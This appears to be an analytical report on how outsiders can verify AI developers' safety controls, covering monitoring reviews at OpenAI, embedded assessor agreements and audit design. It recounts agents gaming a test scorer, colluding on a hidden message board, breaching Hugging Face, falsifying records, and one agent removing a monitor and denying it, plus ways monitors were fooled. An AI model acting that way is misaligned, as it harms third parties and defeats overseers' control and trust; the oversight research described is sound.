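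Comparing the records can reveal failures that no single record would show. If the two hashes differ, the developer scanned one file and trained on another. If the customer's first request came before the release decision, the model was in use before the developer had finished checking it. The original model's results are also necessary, because a retrained model that answers 3% of harmful requests has become worse if the original answered 0.5%, but not if the original also answered 3%.

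The outside reviewer would also need a list of all fine-tuning jobs, including those that the developer rejected. A reviewer who picks 59 jobs at random and finds that every one went through all the checks can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of jobs skipped a check. Lowering that limit to 1% requires a sample of 299 jobs. But a sample from the scanner's log can't include jobs that bypassed the scanner. Billing records would make a better list, since the developer has a commercial reason to record every job it charges for. The reviewer should also ask about jobs that nobody paid for, such as free trials and jobs that the developer's staff ran for a partner.

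An ordinary customer can learn very little about whether a developer screens fine-tuning files as it claims to. Submitting a harmless file shows at most that the screening accepts harmless files. Submitting a harmful one without permission would break the developer's rules, and if the screening failed, the tester would have created a dangerous model. With the developer's agreement, a reviewer could submit marked test jobs and keep the resulting models unavailable to customers. The staff who run the screening should not know which jobs are tests, because they might check those more carefully.

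## Outside reviews of monitoring inside the companies

Monitoring is the deployment control that users see least, because it can alert the developer's staff without changing the reply. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor whose failure would have been hard to notice from outside. It reviews the company's internal coding agents, which are AI models that write and run software for employees. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that a second model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read each session within 30 minutes of its end, including the agent's private reasoning, and passed suspicious cases to people. In five months it reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by OpenAI's own testers. No real session triggered the highest alert level.

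OpenAI said that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately. This is mildly reassuring, though employees can report only what they notice. OpenAI also said that less than 0.1% of traffic remained unmonitored, but acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how much misconduct the monitor missed in real work.

An outsider can check figures like these only with access to the company's systems or records. Outsiders got some of that access in three reviews in 2026, all of which concerned AI agents that the companies were using or testing internally.

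### The Frontier Risk Report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out the broadest of the three reviews. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts). Each also supplied non-public information about what those models could do and how the company used and monitored AI internally.

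METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without any human knowing or allowing it. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, with monitoring under opportunity. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected the robustness agents could achieve to grow substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

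METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Much of the evidence came from the companies' own descriptions of their monitoring. The exception was Anthropic, where a METR researcher worked for some weeks with access to internal systems and tested the monitors directly. An Anthropic employee had set up that collaboration separately from the wider assessment.

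The researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI model and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that current models would find this very hard. The monitors hadn't seen the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which correspond to a model's chain of thought, which a monitor can read. METR believes the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had seen this material.

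That argument works only if a model has to write its plans down. METR had several reasons to think models did have to. The design of each company's most capable model made long chains of step-by-step reasoning impossible without written text, and METR also tested how well models performed when they couldn't write any. It also relied on self-attestation by the companies that they hadn't deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. A developer could invalidate the argument by changing its model's design, even if the monitor stayed the same, so the conclusion needs to be checked again for each new generation of models.

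### Two researchers inside OpenAI

The second review covered one company in much more depth. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI as an embedded assessor from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a developer's premises or systems under agreed terms. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two researchers could see internal code, documentation and the monitor's prompts, and that they interviewed about a dozen staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building.

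According to the broadcaster CNA, the exercise aimed to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and to find out whether agents could in principle disable or get around the monitor. The researchers found several flaws that could have let an agent act unobserved, including one that could have hidden hundreds of its actions. For at least one flaw, their access was too limited to check whether any agent had ever used it.

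Some of the results favoured OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), a blog's account of METR's post, reports that the monitor appeared to fail on fewer than 0.2% of requests. The monitor also received everything the agent had seen, with a few minor exceptions. This second finding matters because a monitor that reads only part of a session could easily mistake a harmful step for a routine one.

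The findings cover the system through 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. The company told the evaluators that it had since patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood haven't evaluated that claim, so the public has only OpenAI's word for the repairs, as it did with the safeguards on GPT-5.5. A second visit could be much shorter, since the researchers would mostly need to repeat the attacks that had worked.

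Constantin quotes METR as saying that this kind of monitor must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from the agents it watches. A company would ask much less of a program that looks for honest mistakes. METR's demand is also fairly practical by now, because Constantin's outlet had reported a day before METR's post that a GPT-6 Astra agent at OpenAI removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

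### How much traffic the monitor covered

The pilot's most useful result for an outsider is an estimate of monitoring coverage. METR judged that roughly 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, which leaves 6% to 25% outside. OpenAI had said in March that less than 0.1% was outside. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 60, but this does not necessarily mean that the company was wrong.

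The two figures have different denominators. OpenAI's March figure was for internal coding agents. METR's range, as Bot Mutiny describes it, covers all internal agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 that passed through OpenAI's Responses API. An agent that sorts documents or runs experiments could count in METR's total but not in OpenAI's. Both figures could be true if OpenAI monitored almost all of its coding agents' traffic and a smaller share of its other agents' traffic.

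METR also made an estimate for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and this comes much closer to what OpenAI was describing.

| Figure | Traffic in the denominator | Period | Share outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's claim | Internal coding agents | March 2026 | Less than 0.1% outside coverage |
| METR's broad estimate | Internal agents using the Responses API, on models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | On and before 21 July 2026 | 6% to 25% not eligible |
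| METR's Codex estimate | The part of that traffic used by internal Codex agents | On and before 21 July 2026 | 0.8% not eligible |
| METR's estimate of one gap | Eligible internal Codex traffic | May to July 2026 | About 10% eligible but probably not monitored |

METR's closest matching figure, 0.8%, is at least eight times OpenAI's, but this doesn't show that the March claim was false when OpenAI made it. In the four months between the two figures, OpenAI may have added tools or ways of running Codex that the monitor didn't cover. METR also counted only the stronger models, while the March claim, as Tarre reports it, had no such limit. Traffic can also mean requests, sessions or amounts of text, and a few very long unmonitored sessions would make up a much larger share of text than of sessions.

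The word "eligible" makes a larger difference. Traffic was eligible if OpenAI intended it to reach a monitor, and a fault could still stop it from getting there. METR found one such fault, which probably left about a tenth of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July. The share that the monitor actually read was therefore about

0.992 × 0.90 = 0.893

or 89%, so nearly 11% went unread. The failed requests, at under 0.2%, barely change the result.

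OpenAI's staff already knew about this gap when the researchers arrived, and fixed it during the visit. The 10% is a rough estimate because OpenAI hadn't logged the data needed to calculate it properly. A developer that wants outsiders to confirm its monitoring coverage should therefore log both what the monitor receives and what it fails to receive.

Bot Mutiny compares the 0.1% and the 10% in the headline of a related article. The comparison is a fair warning about how far a stated coverage figure can be from the traffic a monitor actually reads. It is less fair as a correction of OpenAI, because it sets traffic outside the monitor's intended reach in March against traffic that a fault kept from the monitor between May and July. Checking the March figure would require knowing whether the same fault existed then and whether OpenAI had counted intended or actual monitoring.

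METR's broad range leaves out agents on a separate service that OpenAI uses for research, whose traffic METR couldn't measure. If that service carried as much traffic as the Responses API, coverage of the two together could be anywhere from about 38% (if the monitor read none of the research traffic) to 97% (if it read all of it). When the exercise began, the monitor also didn't cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI told METR that it had monitored some of those training runs between March and June.

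A percentage also doesn't show what the unmonitored agents were doing. The unmonitored 6% to 25% might have been routine clerical work or the riskiest experiments. In July, OpenAI's agents caused a serious incident in a part of the company where the monitor wasn't running.

### The Hugging Face investigation

Early that month OpenAI ran its models through ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit known flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that some agents, whose tasks were impossible because of unintended faults in the test, began looking for ways to cheat. These agents found traces of one another in a shared software store and turned part of it into a message board.

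About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Many worked together on ways to trick the program that scored the test. On 11 July this led about 700 agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

OpenAI later acknowledged that it hadn't switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour (conduct the company doesn't intend) during those evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

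Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation, so their report doesn't assess monitoring as a control. It is still relevant to verification because it shows how well outsiders can reconstruct events from a developer's records.

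The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. That kind of search can easily miss agents that prepared the attack without carrying it out. After the investigators pointed out the limits of the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

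The investigators then tested whether the larger set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had small pieces missing. An auditor could check the completeness of a monitoring log in the same way.

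Agents had also deliberately falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out that some agent had altered its records without leaving a trace.

### AI agents as investigators

Three people couldn't read this material in six days. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, writes that the transcripts alone were as long as about 10,000 novels. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than the three could check.

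The analysis agents made mistakes that a competent person probably wouldn't have made. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. When an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent description, the first analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

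GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation and produced 122 of the 1,196 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

Albergotti takes the episode as evidence that people can't count on AI to keep other AI in check. One hurried investigation with one model is limited support for such a broad conclusion, and Wijk and colleagues say they couldn't have done the work in the time they had without AI. Some of their findings also depend less on the analysis agents, such as the size of the message board and the completeness of the transcripts, which rest on counts and samples that a person can repeat. Their accounts of what particular agents were thinking are weaker, because in many cases nobody had read the transcript closely enough to confirm them.

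A future investigation could reduce the problem by using a model from a different developer. It could also plant transcripts with known misconduct among the real ones and report what share the AI readers found, so that its conclusions come with an error rate.

OpenAI says it has learned from the incident, and on 29 October it described a larger monitoring system, which Diario TI summarises. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the company says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It says it also monitors all internal Codex traffic. When OpenAI replayed the July events through the new system, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents first broke out, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of that replay, and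 the company already knew what its monitors had to find.

The claim about Codex is easier to test, because METR has already estimated coverage for much the same traffic. A reviewer with the access the pilot allowed could recalculate the figure and check whether it has risen from 99.2% to 100%, meaning that all eligible traffic now reaches the monitor.

The new system could also help an outsider estimate how many problems it misses. Its first layer consists of cheap detectors, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag to a more careful AI reviewer. If that reviewer found 10 real problems in the sample, the detectors would probably have missed about 200 in total (10/0.05). The estimate would leave out any problems the reviewer failed to recognise, but it would still be an improvement on March, when OpenAI had no confident figure for misses in real work.

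### What the companies could keep out of print

In all three reviews, companies had some form of contractual right to redact the assessor's public report. The terms differed in ways that affect how much a reader can infer from the published text.

| | Frontier Risk Report | METR and Redwood pilot | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private output | A report to each company | A 61-page report to OpenAI | A longer private report to OpenAI |
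| Public output | A full report on all four companies | A brief, high-level post | A detailed report |
| What the company could remove | Its own non-public information | Anything it considered confidential or sensitive | Any non-public information, apart from the scope and terms of the work |
| What the reviewers could disclose about removals | Any that METR thought highly relevant to its conclusions | Nothing without OpenAI's agreement | Whether important material was missing that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe |

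The pilot had the deepest access to a monitor and the most restrictive terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that METR and Redwood had been free to disclose redactions in some earlier evaluations. Even the leaders of the two organisations received a 38-page version that OpenAI had redacted. METR stands by every finding it published, but readers of the public post can't tell whether a subject is missing because the researchers found nothing or because OpenAI removed it.

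OpenAI had some good reasons for caution. The case for keeping the details of a safeguard private also applies to monitors, and companies worry that evaluators who work on their premises could carry secrets to rivals. Neither reason applies to a statement of how many findings OpenAI removed and what they were about, for example two about coverage and one about security. The pilot was meant to test deep access rather than to inform the public, and both nonprofits expect more openness in future evaluations. All three reviews took place before the November 2026 agreements on embedded assessors.

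The Frontier Risk Report had better formal terms, because the companies had no right to approve the final text. But until they approved the release of their information, they could leave the project without any public notice. A company with poor monitoring had more reason to leave, so the report could make the industry look better than it is. Four companies appear in the report, and readers can't know whether others withdrew.

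METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. Wijk and colleagues add that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. A commenter under METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does, which seems right as long as access is voluntary. The reviewers therefore had reasons to hold back criticism, so the criticism in these reports deserves more weight than the praise.

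### Customer traffic

None of the three reviews measured how well a company monitors its customers. The monitors in the Frontier Risk Report and the pilot are designed to detect AI agents that act against their developer's wishes. A monitor for customer traffic is mostly meant to detect people who want help with something harmful, and it may use different classifiers, staff and records. METR's 75% to 94% therefore doesn't show what share of ChatGPT or Claude conversations a classifier reads. The outside tests of Claude Fable 5.1 did concern a public product, but they measured whether its safeguards stopped particular requests, not how much customer traffic those safeguards reached.

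OpenAI said in October that its expanded system covers part of the external use of its models, with adjustments. This has the same weakness as the company's March figure, since "part" could mean most conversations or very few. Earlier that month, the EU's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, including how they monitor the use of their models, but a company's reply is still its own account.

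A review of customer monitoring would involve conversations that belong to other people, which is rarely a problem with internal agents. Reviewers could avoid reading most of them. To estimate coverage, they need only the number of requests each product received and the number the monitor processed. They would also have to count separately the customers whose data the developer has agreed not to retain, because people may be unable to review their conversations later. Planted test messages would let reviewers estimate the effect of monitoring without reading real conversations. The pilot at OpenAI has shown that a developer can give outsiders the access to code, settings and staff that such a review would require.

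## Audit standards and embedded assessors

METR and Redwood's findings describe OpenAI's monitor as it stood on 21 July 2026, and OpenAI has changed it since. A single review can't show that a control works all year, so the checks have to continue. In their 2026 proposal for audits of AI companies, Brundage and colleagues recommend checking more often what changes faster. Auditors would periodically assess governance and safety culture in depth, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor API behaviour and configuration continuously.

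They also want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Suppose an auditor finds that a classifier flags 90% of planted requests. If the developer raised the classifier's threshold, the finding would lapse that day.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader who knows only that a company was audited can't tell whether the auditor spent two weeks testing one product or a year inside the company. To make the difference clear, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), ranging from time-limited audits of single systems to continuous verification that can withstand deception.

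| Level | Reliance on the company | What the auditor can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements | Risks across the company, more broadly than at AAL-1 | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
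| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Takes the fewest assumptions for granted | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out serious deception. At AAL-1, a dishonest developer could show the auditor genuine records from its best product and not mention the others. Deception would be harder at AAL-2, because the auditor would see more kinds of records and the developer would have to make them all agree. But a developer willing to forge several sets might still succeed. The summer pilot at OpenAI probably falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2, since the researchers could read code and interview staff but examined only OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

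The proposed access includes model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope and level. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to a few auditors on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system analyse it and pass on a summary. The second option needs care because AI agents in the Hugging Face investigation made errors that three experienced people struggled to catch, even though they could look up the original transcripts.

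Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce co-wrote the proposal, so organisations that do this kind of work helped to define it. Their expertise is a good reason to involve them, but they would also benefit from demand for audits. The proposal partly addresses this by calling for a separate body to audit the auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation.

### Claims that an assessor can test

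OpenAI published its priorities for outside assessors in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and can be tested with evidence. Developers should specify which risks each claim addresses, when it applies, and what it assumes or leaves out. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing an activity's risks, and acknowledges the remaining risk.

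OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence in a safety case is sound and whether staff followed the case's conditions. The second check amounts to a test of operating effectiveness. For example, a safety case might allow a risky model on condition that a monitor reads all its traffic. An assessor could agree with the reasoning but then find that the monitor had read only four-fifths of the traffic.

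Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models work covertly against their developers, is organising its assessment of OpenAI around four claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes them from OpenAI's announcement: training did not give models an incentive for subversion, strong tests do not elicit subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. A single confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use. If Apollo finds no attempt, the strength of that evidence will depend on its access to records of internal use. The claim about detection is easier to test directly, because Apollo could plant examples of such reasoning and count how many the monitors find.

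Under claim-based assessment, a company can avoid scrutiny of a control by making no claim about it. If a developer has published nothing about its fine-tuning gate, for example, the assessor has nothing to confirm or refute. Open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim or an assessment, helps address this gap. OpenAI has described its earlier work with independent laboratories in these terms. A thorough audit would need both approaches, so that the assessor could check the published claims and also look for controls that ought to exist.

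The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard concerns the minimum conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions in its final report. If every assessor did so, readers could compare these conditions without piecing them together from blog posts and interviews.

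### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size and length of its project, and Transluce gives the most detailed account of its terms.

| Assessor | Subject | People and time | What the public should get |
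|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their alignment or controls, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a further test of monitors | Two assessments, the second agreed only in preliminary form | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
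| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | An on-site team for six weeks, due to start in early December | One report, covering released models only |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs | Embedded researchers | Findings as the work progresses, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

None of the four projects examines controls on customers. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI wrote that these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use". METR's second project comes closest because it tests monitoring, but it follows an earlier exercise that concerned OpenAI's own agents. Nobody in this phase is due to check who gets into Daybreak, what the fine-tuning gate rejects, or how many ChatGPT conversations a classifier scans.

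OpenAI's September priorities went further, and included safety cases for external deployment and tests of whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and keep users from getting dangerous help in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI had good reason to start with internal use, where the July incident began. But the case for examining customer controls is about as strong, because OpenAI left the replacement safeguards on GPT-5.5 without outside confirmation in April. The terms of the November agreements also matter for customer controls, since OpenAI is likely to use them as a model for later audits.

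### Staff, records and publication

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want to vet people entering its offices, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a capable critic without readers knowing. Transluce could address this by reporting how many people OpenAI turned down and on which of the three grounds.

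Access to OpenAI's employees is more restricted. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has a list of employees it may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer not on the list who wanted to report a broken filter to Apollo would therefore have to let OpenAI know. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

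Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from gossip and misunderstandings. But if an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, and Apollo can't access the logs that would prove it, OpenAI can keep the statement out of the report by declining to attest. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. If OpenAI does attest, the statement is still a self-attestation, although a formal one that could embarrass the company if it proved false.

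The redaction terms are better than those of the summer pilot, when METR and Redwood couldn't disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and can say publicly if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

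Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish any results about internal-only models. No explanation can fully make up for this restriction. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see them. The restriction would matter little in an audit of customer controls, because customers use released models.

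The right to report refused access may be the most useful term for outsiders. Transluce can ask for more access as the work goes on, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. If Transluce asked for the complete log of a test and received only selected entries, a reader could discount the result without seeing any of the log.

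Disputes over access and redactions go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly if the earlier steps aren't enough. The agreement describes the committee as independent, and it is probably under less pressure from product deadlines than the executives are. But it is still part of OpenAI, so nobody wholly outside the organisation decides these disputes.

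### The promise of "employee-like" access

In September, after Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's systems. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that, so by its account the promise remains unfulfilled in at least one of the four projects.

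Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Lack of Slack access would matter a great deal in an audit of a deployment control, because the first record of a broken classifier is likely to be a message between engineers, and a short outage may never reach a formal report. Full access would also expose personnel matters and business plans, so a developer could instead let auditors search only the channels of the teams that build and run the control. This would give auditors most of the benefit.

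Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had fired him and two other safety researchers shortly before. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Korbak knows how such access works in practice, but he is in a dispute with the company.

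Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Those grounds are broad enough to cover almost any log or piece of source code, so their effect will depend on how often OpenAI uses them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the terms it quotes come from Apollo's announcement.

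OpenAI responds that embedded assessments have no settled standard yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was already giving them access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 that has broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. This plan is some evidence for OpenAI's account of the pilot as a first phase. If the 2027 terms keep the same list of approved employees and limits on records, Korbak's explanation will look more likely.

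CNA reports that the companies fear leaks to rivals. That fear justifies checks on devices and on what assessors do next, and perhaps limits on access to unreleased designs. It is a weaker reason to withhold a filter's operating records, because a rival would learn very little from the number of requests the filter processed each hour.

Mowshowitz takes a position between OpenAI and its harshest critics. He welcomes the pilots because the assessors are credible and the questions are valuable, but says the pilots don't meet Altman's commitment. This seems right. A narrow assessment by capable people can still find serious faults, as the summer pilot did, but OpenAI shouldn't present it as the access Altman promised.

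Anthropic's pledge was initially the stronger of the two, but outsiders can learn little from a pledge of access until they can read the terms. METR published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and NPR reports that it concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. Anthropic therefore let outsiders examine a sensitive subject, though not one closely related to customer controls. For Google and Meta, the closest public example appears to be METR's Frontier Risk Report from earlier in 2026, which also covered internal agents.

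### Who pays, who sets the scope and who can stop

Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR also accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. At Apollo Research, anyone with a financial interest in an organisation takes no part in evaluating it. These rules remove the most direct way for a developer to buy a favourable result.

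An assessor that refuses payment from developers depends on donors and may not be able to stay for years. Financial auditors can carry out continuing audits partly because their clients pay them, but that payment also puts pressure on them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other payment models. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that an independent body would use to hire auditors, so that no auditor would depend on the company it had just examined for its next contract.

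Goodfire has the weakest claim to independence of the four. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying it still makes their financial relationship unusual. Goodfire could still make OpenAI's models safer, but readers should treat its findings more like a supplier's than an auditor's.

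OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues recommend both, with cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't choose whichever auditor asks for the least. The length of the work, its subject and the assessor's access differ across OpenAI's four agreements, which shows why standard terms would help.

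The choice of scope probably matters more than money here. METR will set its own priorities, but only within the training run and access OpenAI has agreed to. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR outlined in its October proposal. In that proposal, METR said evaluators would ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

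Under the PCAOB standard for audits of financial controls, an auditor who can't do the necessary work because of restrictions on scope must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. An assessor of an AI developer could apply the same rule to each claim, and write "no opinion" beside any control whose records the developer had withheld.

Under OpenAI's September principles, developers also get time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible when anyone could exploit a flaw in a filter. But publishing only the repaired version's result would mislead the public, so the report should give the original result, the date of the repair and the result of a second test.

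Access to closed models also depends more on the developer's consent than access to open ones does. METR lists its evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships, but lists its evaluations of models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, as having no company involvement. If OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could still test the public products, but it would lose access to the training records and the monitors' logs.

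ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI as acting under political pressure and points to its commitments under the White House accord on AI. Such pressure can fade, but the public announcements offer a little protection. Apollo has promised two reports and Transluce one, and people would notice if they never appeared, whereas a company could drop out of the Frontier Risk Report unnoticed.

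### A six-month audit of one control

An audit of a customer-facing control could use the same kind of access for a narrower purpose. Before auditing the hypothetical developer's claim that it monitors all traffic for biological misuse, the auditor and the developer would restate the claim in testable terms: from 1 January to 30 June, a named classifier reads every request to every product, flags at least 90% of requests in agreed categories, and sends each flag to a person who reviews it within 24 hours.

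| When | What the auditor does | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | Lists the products from billing and network records, and follows a test request through each | A product whose traffic never reaches the classifier |
| Every day | Receives a hash of the classifier, its settings and the list of products it covers | A new hash with no matching entry in the change log |
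| At random times | Sends 520 planted requests in total, about 20 a week | A share of flags clearly below 90% |
| Every month | Draws 500 requests at random from the servers' records and looks for them in the classifier's log | Any request that the classifier did not read |
| Late March and late June | Visits the company, the first time without notice, to interview staff and read incident records | An outage or a change that the developer had not disclosed |

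As with fine-tuning jobs, the monthly sample has to come from a record that the control doesn't produce, here the servers' record of every request they answered. Over six months the auditor would check 3,000 requests. If the classifier had read all of them, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it read more than 99.9% of requests during the period.

The sample could still miss short outages. With steady traffic, 3,000 random requests would almost certainly include some from any given day. But those six months contain 4,344 hours, and the chance of drawing at least one request from a particular hour is only 1 − (4,343/4,344)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 50%. The developer should therefore provide hourly totals of requests answered and requests read. An hour in which the servers answered 200,000 requests and the classifier read none would be obvious from the totals without any sampling.

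The planted requests test whether the classifier catches misuse. They should vary in wording and language, come from what look like ordinary customer accounts, and ask for information that is already public, so that a failure doesn't create a new danger. A few people at the developer would have to approve the exercise in advance, but the staff who run the classifier and review its flags shouldn't know when the requests will be sent or from which accounts.

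If the classifier flagged 468 of the 520 requests, the rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 92%. This result would be consistent with the claim but wouldn't establish it, since the true rate could be slightly lower. It would also apply only to the kinds of request the auditor had planted. People who invent a new code word may get past the classifier much more than 10% of the time.

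The auditor should look up each of the 52 missed requests in the classifier's log. If the log shows that the classifier processed the request and labeled it harmless, the classifier's design is at fault. If the request isn't in the log, the classifier never received it, and the developer has a coverage problem. The auditor can also trace each flagged request to its reviewer and check how long the review took and what happened to the account.

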